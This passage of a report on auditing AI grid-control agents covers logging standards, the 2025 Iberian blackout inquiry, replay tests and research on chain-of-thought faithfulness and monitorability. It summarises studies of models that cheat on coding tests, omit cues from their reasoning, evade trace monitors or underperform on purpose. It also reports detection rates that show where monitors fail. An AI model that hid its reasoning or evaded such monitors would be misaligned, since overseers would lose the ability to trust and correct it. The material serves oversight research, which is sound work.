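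The firm's log is signed and passes verification, but it lists three emails and the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged route, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

The most useful part of Zhao's analysis shows that one proven violation is enough to contradict a claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the record includes every relevant action. The proof compares two possible worlds. On the invented grid, suppose the agent's March log shows three line openings, each with a valid check. In one world, those were the only openings. In the other, the agent also opened a fourth line without a check and didn't log it. The log is the same in both worlds, but the claim that every opening had a valid check is true only in the first. An auditor who has only that log and wants never to be wrong must therefore answer "undecidable".

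Zhao derives three conditions from this argument. Coverage has to be shown by evidence that would reveal an unrecorded action, such as a log the agent doesn't write. Approval has to be tied to the details of the action, so an operator who agreed to "switching to relieve overloads" has not necessarily approved opening the tie. And auditors must test whether a log is complete separately from whether anyone has altered it. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain on the log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

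Infrastructure is easier to audit this way than office work, because circuit breakers, relays and meters can keep their own records, and it is hard to open a line without leaving a trace in several of them. However, the proofs assume that the second writer is accurate and outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it. If the same team can edit the substation's records, much of the advantage disappears.

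### What the draft standards ask for

Two unfinished standards are meant to settle which events a system must log under Article 12 of the AI Act. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical groundwork for logging in AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. In September 2026, the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was awaiting approval.

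The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which the European standards body CEN lists as *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines auditability as the ability to collect and provide the evidence that an audit needs. Many of its triggers for logging are signs of trouble, such as software errors, unusual inputs, attacks and drift in the model's behaviour. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the logs must capture error codes and severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalation, along with times and component identifiers. This would cover much of the context that Nian and colleagues find missing from agents' logs. But triggers like these can miss a controller that has learned a wrong rule, because it can make a confident decision on ordinary inputs without any error.

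The draft acknowledges that developers and others "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". Given the proposition about missing fields, this is a serious problem, because people may well discover which field they needed only during the first audit of a new agent.

The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability of an authority or provider to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition does not require an explanation of the system's behavior. An agent that opens the tie whenever the evening turns cold could therefore meet it, since switching lines is the agent's intended purpose.

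Retention matters as well. Where harm is irreversible, the draft extends the Act's six-month minimum until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

### Eleven months for ninety seconds

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the failures cascaded over about 90 seconds and that Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW. The inquiry into the blackout shows how much work it takes to reconstruct the events even when no AI agent is among the causes.

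After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. The panel planned to reconstruct the events and determine the causes in a first report, then make recommendations in a second, according to WattClarity's *ENTSO-E is also investigating the 28 April 2025 blackout*. The first report came out in October 2025, a little over five months after the blackout, but it covered only the facts. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) describes how 45 experts used data from power stations, large grid users and network operators to establish the state of the system, the sequence of events and the restoration. They left the detailed analysis of root causes to the final report, which was published in March 2026.

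By then the panel had 49 members, and experts from two unaffected operators chaired it. It found no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026) describes an interaction of oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differing voltage regulation practices, rapid drops in output and generator disconnections. The cascade lasted about a minute and a half, and the final report on it runs to 472 pages.

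To establish the actions and circumstances, the panel had to gather records from many separate organisations and fit them onto one timeline. Finding the reasons took about as long, even though engineers have equations for how generators, lines and voltages behave. They can put the recorded values into a model of the grid and see whether the simulated grid fails in the same way. A learned controller would add a component that has no such theory. Its weights determine its behaviour exactly, but they don't break it down into causes an engineer would recognise.

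The timetable also makes six months of log retention look short. An agent's logs from 28 April could lawfully have been deleted by the end of October, when the panel had only just begun to examine root causes, unless investigators had secured them early or another duty required keeping them.

### A complete record of an unexplained decision

Nian and colleagues considered interpretability as a sixth condition but rejected it because they thought record fidelity largely covers it, though their definition of record fidelity suggests it doesn't. They define it as the share of fields needed to reconstruct an action's "externally meaningful effect". For the tie, those fields are the switch, the time, the command and the movement of the breaker. A log with all four scores 100% even though it doesn't record why the agent acted.

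The problem is clearer under Zhao's method of comparing two worlds. In one world the city's controller responds to the overload, and in the other it has learned to respond to cold evenings. Tonight both controllers receive the same measurements and send the same command at 19:42. If a check passed at 19:39, both followed the five-minute rule. The two logs match in every entry, so an auditor gives both controllers the same verdict and cannot tell from the record of this one permitted decision which controller the city has.

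"Interpretability" here may mean only that an auditor can understand the records, in which case the claim is reasonable. Nian and colleagues also limit their framework to rules that a machine can check, and they write elsewhere that "a blocked action still needs an explanation". An action the rules allowed needs one at least as much, because nothing flagged it when it happened.

The agent's reason for an action matters even when the action was good, because whoever decides whether to keep using the agent needs to know how it will behave next time. An engineer with the evening's measurements can confirm that opening the tie cleared the overload, and that may be enough to close the file on that evening. But the engineer supplied that justification, and the agent may have had nothing like it.

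The log also doesn't show whether the controller weighed the city's less secure supply against the price of using the gas plant. The company could write a rule about that trade-off, and records could then show whether the controller followed it. But rules only cover what somebody foresaw, and one reason to use a learned controller is that nobody could write down everything it should do.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a reusable software design called an action audit trail, which should record why an agent decided to act as well as what it did. The plan includes storing the agent's chain of reasoning, but the example code has no field for a reason. It stores the time, the session, the action and its phase, and any error details. Adding a field for reasons would be easy. An agent built on a language model could fill it with its reasoning trace, the plans it rejected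 and the documents it consulted, but an auditor would then have to find out whether that text faithfully explained the decision.

### Running the decision again

An investigator can try to repeat the decision instead of relying on what the agent wrote down. Repeating it exactly requires the version of the model that was running, the surrounding software and every input, including anything the agent had stored from earlier steps. It also requires the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. If the agent looked up a weather forecast, the investigator needs the forecast as it stood at 19:42, because the weather service may have replaced it since.

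Rerunning a decision is quite feasible for a small controller on the company's own computer. The rerun should produce the same command, and the investigator can then read every intermediate number, which would be far too much data to log routinely. Rerunning a large language model's decision is harder. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and one is usually drawn at random. Saving the random seed makes this choice repeatable, and so does setting the model to always pick the most likely option. Even so, two runs may differ because the probabilities themselves can shift slightly.

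Rounding can cause a language model to answer the same request differently. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups the additions. The same request may therefore produce slightly different word probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually makes no difference, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards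 builds on that word.

Engineers can force the hardware to add numbers in a fixed order, though this slows it somewhat. A grid company that rents its model from a provider may not be able to insist on this, and the provider may have withdrawn the model before the inquiry begins. The investigator can then only run a similar agent many times and report, say, that it opened the tie in 93 runs out of 100. This result is stronger evidence of what such agents tend to do than of what this one did.

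A perfect replay is useful because it lets the investigator rerun a decision as often as they like and experiment on it, but it doesn't explain the decision by itself.

### Experiments on reasons and alternatives

To establish why the agent acted, an investigator would need to see the controller's internal numbers during the decision, which is deeper access than outside auditors usually get. They would also need a way to match some of those numbers to concepts that people use, such as the loading of South–City. They could then test their explanation, which would otherwise be only plausible, by suppressing those numbers and rerunning the decision to see whether it changes.

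Alternatives are easier to investigate, at least for a single decision. The investigator reruns the controller with the same overload but changes the temperature from 2°C to 25°C. If the agent no longer opens the tie, temperature contributed to the decision. A series of actions is harder to investigate because each action changes what happens next. If the agent had called on the gas plant at 19:42, the flows at 19:50 would have been different, so the investigator needs a simulation of the grid as well as a copy of the agent, and errors in the simulation can make the answers wrong.

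Investigators also cannot try every alternative. A controller with ten inputs, each tested at ten values, has ten billion combinations. Testing them all at a thousandth of a second each would take about 116 days, and with twenty inputs it would take about three billion years. Investigators have to choose which alternatives to test, and someone who had never suspected the temperature would probably not think of changing it. A faithful explanation would identify the inputs that matter, and investigators could use reruns to check whether the explanation holds.

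IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, puts reasons and alternatives at separate levels. It rates transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, written information and training material are enough for the lowest levels. At level 3, the system must be able to tell a user why it just did something, and at level 4 it must also be able to say what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The grid agent could show both kinds of answer on the operator's screen. An auditor could check the hypothetical answer by running the controller in that situation, but checking the answer to "why" would require experiments on the controller's internal workings.

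## Do an agent's stated reasons show how it decided?

Most new agents run on language models. A language model computes each word by passing the text so far through a network with billions of weights, so it has no rules to display as MYCIN did. It can still write an explanation in fluent English as easily as it writes a switching command. Because many agents give their reasons this way, experiments on their internal workings, which take a lot of resources, can seem unnecessary.

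An agent may state its reasons before or after it acts. The reasoning trace, which researchers usually call a chain of thought, comes before. Each written step becomes input for what the model generates next, so the trace can affect the action. A trace is faithful if its steps led to the action and it leaves out no important influence. If an operator asks afterwards why the agent opened the tie, the answer cannot have affected the decision. That answer is faithful only if the model still has some access to what produced the decision and the answer describes it correctly. Rereading the saved trace would help only if the trace was faithful.

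An agent's stated reason is no more likely to be true because it sounds plausible. A language model has learned from documents what engineers write when they switch lines, so it could produce "Tie opened to relieve South–City" whatever had caused the decision. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that such explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using traces nevertheless treated them as explanations, including 16 of 42 on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

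### Planting a cue

Since nobody can look up a model's true reasons, researchers create cases in which they know one of the causes. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. They keep only the cases where the answer changes to C. In these, the cue very probably caused the change, and they check whether the trace mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

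Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of cue in questions for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cue appeared in Claude's traces in 25% of cases and in R1's in 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

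Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and a language model acting as judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the traces. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not reliably better. It also depended on the cue:

| What the cue claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
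|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages vary between tests and judging methods. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double Chen and colleagues' figure, probably because Young's cues were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. A second way of judging the same traces raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's from 68.3% to 98.9%.

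Young also searched for keywords related to the cue and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though a habit of keeping answers short could produce the same numbers. Either way, a company that stores only its agent's final messages loses most of these mentions.

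A cue mentioned in passing may be harder to find in the trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan (2026) compared nudges phrased as passing remarks with direct instructions to act on the nudge and conceal it. In two of four settings, monitors detected the passing remarks 41 to 46 percentage points less often. Detection fell further, to as little as 5%, with the kind of instructions a developer might add to reduce bias, though the remark still influenced the model's behaviour. The temperature on the invented grid resembles a passing remark because it is one reading among many and comes with no instruction to use it.

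### Is an incomplete reason an unfaithful one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test treats incomplete reasons as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, so any account of them in sentences must leave something out. They applied other tests to traces that had failed the cue test. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one written step at a time. For some models, at least half of the failed traces that were suitable for the unlearning test passed it.

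They also sampled several traces per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the cue. With 16 traces per question and the professor cue, one model reached nearly 90%, while two others stayed below 50%. For cues hidden in metadata or visual marks, sampling more traces made little difference.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful traces is sound, but it doesn't help an auditor much. If each trace has a 13% chance of including a cue, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of 16 independent traces will include it. But the auditor has only the trace that preceded the decision at 19:42. If that trace omits the temperature, the auditor can't tell from it whether the temperature affected the decision, even if another trace might have included it.

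Models also give unfaithful reasons when no cues have been planted. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard questions and found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

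Some of the reasoning steps a model writes down may not affect its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps proved necessary. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, depended on their steps much more. The tasks were judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school mathematics problems, and strong models may be able to do both without writing much down.

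All these tests are indirect. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no gold standard exists, because nobody has the model's true reasoning to compare with its stated reasons.

### When a model has to write things down

The best argument for relying on traces comes from how the networks work. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each word through a fixed series of layers, from earlier to later. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A calculation with enough consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the text.

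In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued for monitoring models' written reasoning. They argued that a model must reason in writing on hard tasks and often does so on easier ones. Models that cheat on a task have sometimes written "Let's hack" in their traces. Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity for monitoring fragile and conceded that a trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

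METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the argument with harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that the models could not work out without writing. METR counted a trace as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. For the clue "7 + 8 * 2", a trace that showed the multiplication and the addition would pass even if it claimed that the expression came from a dream. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required writing, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful.

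METR also built a detector to tell from the trace whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. Misconduct may be much rarer in practice than in METR's tests. If one decision in 1,000 had a hidden cause, a detector this accurate would raise about 39 alarms for every 1,000 decisions, 38 of them false. An alarm alone would therefore prove little, but the false alarms would be manageable if a person could check each one.

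### An influence that never gets a sentence

A model may need to write out its reasoning to do a task, even though something can influence its answer without being written out. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, where Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid patients by choosing among ten conditions. They looked at patients whom the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without written reasoning, so it could not have decided first and made up the reasons later.

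They removed one fact about the patient, such as sex, and sampled many traces with and without it. If the model gets the diagnosis right with probability p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is missing, then the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For instance, R is 20% when the probabilities are 50% and 40%. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either as a reason.

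Bürger and colleagues then kept the earlier text, which the model had written without the fact, and inserted the fact only where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. So the fact seems to have had most of its influence by changing the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

A model needs several steps to decode one of METR's clues, but a medical fact such as the patient's sex can influence its decision without taking up a step of its own. Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces become reliable when an influence needs many consecutive steps to process, though they haven't tested this, and their largest model had only 31 billion parameters. On the invented grid, a trace would probably show the calculation that opening the tie puts 150 MW on each route, but it could easily leave out the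 cold.

### How well can a monitor read the trace?

OpenAI now mostly asks whether traces are monitorable rather than whether they are faithful. A trace is monitorable if a monitor, usually a second language model, can use it to predict something about the agent's behaviour. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that leaves out "2×2=4" during a long multiplication. Its trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow the calculation.

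In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of tests called *Monitoring Monitorability*. They measure whether a monitor can tell that a planted change influenced a model's answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor, and monitors that could read the traces did much better than those that had only the model's actions.

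Other researchers have since used the score to follow two models through training (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). Guan and colleagues also corrected one of their own results. In a test of whether models underperform on purpose, monitorability had appeared to fall late in one training run. The original method had kept every case in which the planted change seemed to have any effect, including many in which the effect was due to chance. With stricter selection, too few valid cases remained to report a score for that stage.

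Cruder measures take fewer resources to run. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate reasoning traces for legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the trace includes the reasoning needed for the answer).

Monitorability does appear to have declined in OpenAI's newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Most of the gap came from shorter or nearly empty traces, but in one set of health questions the problem persisted in long traces. The patient's opinion shifted the model's answers, while the trace gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. However, the final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

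Astra can also do much more without a trace. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the case for relying on traces, since fewer tasks now require the model to write out its reasoning. Astra also has more control over the form of its traces than GPT-5.6 Sol. In traces of about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it followed instructions such as using only lowercase letters 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. However, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task needed written reasoning.

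*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods warrant, partly because reading a model's traces misses any reasoning the model doesn't write out.

### Rewarding reasons that look good

When developers reward only correct answers, the reward does not depend on how the model's reasoning trace looks. If they also reward traces for looking safe or sensible, the traces may look better without the model behaving any better. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding polished final answers can have the same effect indirectly, since the same weights produce both the trace and the answer.

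In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an extreme case by training a small coding model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its traces. The model often failed hidden tests, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating solutions. Training GPT-OSS-120B for brevity did less damage, lowering its average score for legibility and coverage on graduate science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 after 200 steps.

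They then tried to repair the traces without using a monitor. For each problem, they sampled several traces and solutions, and rewarded each trace that made its own solution more probable than the average trace did. For instance, if a solution has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average, the trace carries information about what the model will do. A second constraint discouraged the model from giving its traces private meanings. The monitor then caught 37.4% of the cheating solutions and raised false alarms on 3.9% of the others. This was a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

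Anthropic's practice has been not to train on the trace at all, according to the change log of its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025). This removes one danger, but it may not be enough. Astra's traces became less informative even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on them. Models that reason in vectors instead of text would leave even less to read.

If the law required explanations and a regulator judged agents by how reasonable their traces sounded, developers would have a motive to train agents to produce reasonable-sounding traces. For a similar reason, Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing traces to users.

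### Asking the agent afterwards

Language models can describe, to some extent, how they decide. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini make 100 choices on behalf of each of 100 characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers calculated from these choices how much weight each model had given to each attribute of the options, then asked the models to report those weights.

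The reported and calculated weights correlated at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for the smaller model. After the models were trained to report their weights on other decisions, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70. Even at 0.71, the reports account for only about half of the variation in the calculated weights. Some of the agreement might also come from general knowledge, because an outsider could guess what matters in a cereal.

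*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* proposes testing whether a model can learn to describe its own internals better than another model can learn to describe them. If it can't, its explanation is no better than an outsider's.

### What an auditor can infer

Suppose that at 19:42 the grid agent writes in its trace that South–City is at 180 MW, that by its calculation opening the tie will bring each route down to 150 MW, that the security check has passed, and that the tie should therefore open. The auditor can confirm the measurements from the meters and the security check from its log, and can redo the calculation. If everything agrees, the action was justified and the agent wrote the justification before acting, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the agent would have opened the tie without that justification.

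One test is to change the trace. The auditor replaces 150 MW with 170 MW, which would leave both routes overloaded, and lets the agent continue. If the agent still opens the tie, its decision probably didn't depend on the calculation.

An auditor can also test the trace by rerunning the decision at different temperatures. Suppose that, with the same overload, the agent opens the tie in 93 of 100 runs at 2°C and in 62 of 100 at 25°C. By Bürger and colleagues' formula, the cold influenced at least a third of the openings at 2°C. If almost none of those traces mention temperature, the auditor has shown that the agent's traces omit a factor that influences its decisions. But the auditor can't tell from these totals whether the cold influenced the decision at 19:42.

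A reasoning trace that suggests misconduct usually deserves more weight than one that doesn't, because developers have little reason to train a model to write damaging things about itself. It still needs checking against the agent's actions. For example, OpenAI's monitor wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's traces because they contained shortcuts that the model had tried and then reversed.

The answers an agent gives after a decision are most useful when they include predictions that can be checked by rerunning it, such as that it would have left the tie closed at 140 MW. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with their own descriptions, separates such claims about behaviour from claims about internal mechanisms. If the provider has since replaced the model, the answer comes from a different system, which can only guess why the earlier one opened the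 tie.

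## Why does an explanation need a vocabulary that machine and overseer share?

An agent can describe its decision truthfully and still mislead an operator who understands its words differently. Suppose the grid agent opens the tie and then displays "Grid secure". Engineers usually call a grid secure if it could lose any one line without overloading the others, but the agent may have learned to use the word whenever no line is over its limit. With the tie open and the city drawing 300 MW, every line in use carries 150 MW, which is within its limit, so the message is true in the agent's sense. An operator who reads it in the usual sense would wrongly conclude that the grid could safely lose a line. If one route failed, the other would have to carry all 300 MW, nearly twice its limit.

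Mueller and colleagues take from research on conversation the general principle that the language of an explanation has to refer to an understanding that both sides share. Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Donald Michie had already turned this principle into a definition for machines in 1996. Their paper *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle* calls an interaction intelligible to a person if the machine's concept descriptions "maintain logical equivalence with a (growing) subset of the human's concepts".

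Two descriptions are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same situations. With the tie open, the agent's "secure" covers any demand up to 320 MW, while the operator's covers demand only up to 160 MW, the most that one route can carry alone. They agree at 150 MW and at 350 MW but disagree between 160 and 320 MW. The interaction would therefore not meet the definition, even though the operator might hear the agent use the word correctly for months while demand at night is low.

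The definition covers only the concepts that come up in the interaction. The agent may have thousands of others, and the operator may know things the agent doesn't. Both can also add concepts as they work together.

Muggleton and Michie wanted software to have a fast layer for calculation and skill, and a second layer, written in logic, that people could question while the program ran. They imagined an electronic diary that works out from a few mouse clicks that a meeting happens every Thursday except on public holidays, then puts this rule into plain English for its owner to approve. In their design, the logical layer directs the fast one. A modern learned controller has no such layer, so engineers who want one usually have to add it afterwards.

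### Words that people already have

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues argue for adding a vocabulary of symbols that people and the AI system share, whatever the system uses internally. A symbol here is a named concept, such as "line overloaded". They leave open whether machines need symbols to reason well, but argue that machines need them to explain themselves to people and take people's advice.

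Kambhampati and colleagues reject two alternatives to a shared vocabulary. They think having people learn the machine's internal representations would be a poor way for us to design our own future. They also argue that exchanging raw data, such as videos, recorded movements or saliency maps (pictures that highlight the parts of an input that mattered most), overloads people when a task involves a sequence of decisions. They suggest that this overload may be why humans developed symbolic language.

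Muggleton and Michie offer no measurements of this overload, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. They cite an estimate that people take in about 30 bits of information per second. The invented grid has seven main readings (five flows, the demand and the temperature), and a reading with three significant digits holds about 10 bits. A screen that updates every second would show about 70 bits per second, more than twice what the operator can absorb. Most readings barely change from one second to the next, so the actual load is lighter, but a real grid also has far more than five lines.

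Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols to supplement pictures and demonstrations. They also insist that the symbols come from people. A learning system may develop its own abstractions to save effort, but there is little reason to expect these to match human ones.

A shared vocabulary also lets people instruct the machine. In one of the group's systems, a person training an agent names the objects that matter and an object detector finds them in the image, so the person does not have to mark each one by hand. An operator could similarly tell the grid agent to keep the grid secure. But if the agent defined "secure" differently from the operator, it could follow the instruction and still leave the city one failure away from a blackout.

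### Collecting, grounding and expanding the vocabulary

Someone first has to collect the concepts. Users can list them, experts can supply them, or software can extract them from manuals and other documents. This is tedious, so Kambhampati and colleagues suggest building a database of concepts for each field, which many systems could share. Grid operators might contribute "overloaded", "secure" and "peak demand".

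Grounding links each word to the situations or internal machine states it applies to. Engineers usually do this with a classifier, a small program that learns from examples with and without the concept. For everyday objects they can use existing image-recognition systems, because most people agree on what a ladder is. A specialised field needs its own examples, ideally labelled by the people who will read the explanations.

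Even careful labelling can leave a word ambiguous. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier for "secure" on examples with the tie open, using quiet nights below 160 MW as positives and evenings above 320 MW as negatives. Both meanings of "secure" fit every example. The classifier could score 100% on a test drawn from the same nights, whichever meaning it had learned. The engineer would have to test it between 160 and 320 MW to find out which, and would probably think to do that only after noticing that the word had two meanings.

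The vocabulary also has to grow, because the first list will almost always leave something out. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, propose showing the user two situations, one in which an action fails and one in which it succeeds. The user names something that is present only in the success. The system then shows further successes until it has enough evidence for the new concept or the user spots a success without it. This works for concepts that people know but forgot to list. If people lack the concept, the machine would have to teach it, and Sreedharan and colleagues know of no general method for that.

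### Answering "why not?" for an opaque planner

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that explains an agent's plans in words supplied by its users. People don't need to be able to read the agent's own model of its task, but the system must be able to run simulations with that model.

A user first proposes an alternative to the agent's plan, called a foil. The system simulates the foil and finds that it either fails or costs more than the agent's plan. If the foil fails, the system looks for a missing precondition, which is a condition an action needs in order to work.

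On the invented grid, the operator might ask why the agent didn't open West–North instead of the tie. In the simulation, opening West–North sends all 300 MW through West–South, which can carry only 160 MW. Suppose the operators have supplied four concepts. The system checks which of them were absent at 19:42, then simulates opening West–North in many similar situations. If opening it works in any situation where a concept is absent, that concept cannot be a precondition.

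| Concept | Present at 19:42? | What the simulations show |
|---|---|---|
| Security check passed | Yes | Not needed, since it wasn't missing |
| Warm evening | No | Opening the line also works on some cold evenings |
| Gas plant running | No | Opening the line also works with the plant off |
| Demand at or below 160 MW | No | Present every time opening the line works |

The system answers that West–North can open only when demand is at or below 160 MW. If several preconditions are unmet, it names only one, because studies of explanation suggest people prefer a selected cause to a full list.

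If nobody had listed the concept about demand, the simulations would have eliminated every candidate. The system would then report that its vocabulary was insufficient and could prompt the operator for another concept. This is a strength of the method because a system that always produced an answer would have to give a wrong one here.

Foils that work but cost too much need a different answer. Suppose the operator asks why the agent didn't keep the tie closed and call on the gas plant. For a set of concepts c and an action a, the system estimates the lowest cost of the action in any situation where those concepts are present:

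C(c, a) = the minimum of cost(s, a) over all situations s in which c is present

If operating the switch costs €50, and using the plant when demand is above 266 MW never costs less than €2,000 in the simulations, the system can answer that the plant "costs at least €2,000 when demand is above 266 MW". The system starts with as few concepts as possible and adds more only until the minimum cost they imply for the plant exceeds the cost of the agent's plan. The operator learns why the costs differ without having to see the whole cost function.

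### How sure can the system be?

A classifier can wrongly report a concept as absent during a successful run, and strict elimination would then discard the correct candidate. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give each candidate a probability, update it after every run, and drop the candidate only when the probability becomes very low.

For example, suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and the system starts with a probability of 0.5 that the concept is a precondition. The action succeeds in five runs, and the classifier reports the concept as present in all five. If the concept is a precondition, it really was present each time, so each report had a probability of 0.9. If it isn't a precondition, assume that it is present half the time by chance. The probability of each report is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Bayes' rule gives:

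P(precondition) = 0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) = 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031) ≈ 0.95

If the action succeeds a sixth time and the classifier reports the concept as absent, the probability falls to 0.79. The probability also depends on how common the concept is. If the concept were present in 90% of situations, five positive reports would raise the probability only from 0.5 to 0.61, because the concept would usually be present in successful runs anyway.

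The calculation assumes that concepts that aren't preconditions appear as often in successful runs as in others. In their experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues also treated concepts as independent, although they saw that many of the concepts their users listed were correlated. Grid concepts would also be correlated if warm evenings usually have low demand. A probability of 0.95 applies to the concept as the classifier has learned it, which may not be what the operator means by the word.

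### What the experiments found

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on two video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a character climbs ladders and avoids hazards to reach a key. In one foil, the character walked left into a skull instead of jumping over it, and the correct answer was that the character can move left only if no skull is there. The researchers chose ten concepts for each of two screens. In *Sokoban*, the player pushes a box to a target, and the researchers added a switch or special squares that affected pushing. They collected concepts for this game from graduate students who had tried it. Six students produced 25 concepts for one version, 18 of which occurred often enough to use, and seven produced 38 for the other, 32 of which did.

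The system found the right precondition or cost in every case. Its confidence was above 0.99 for the *Sokoban* costs but only about 0.5 for three of the four failures in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because conditions such as "no skull on the left" hold in most situations. It identified those three by eliminating all the other candidates.

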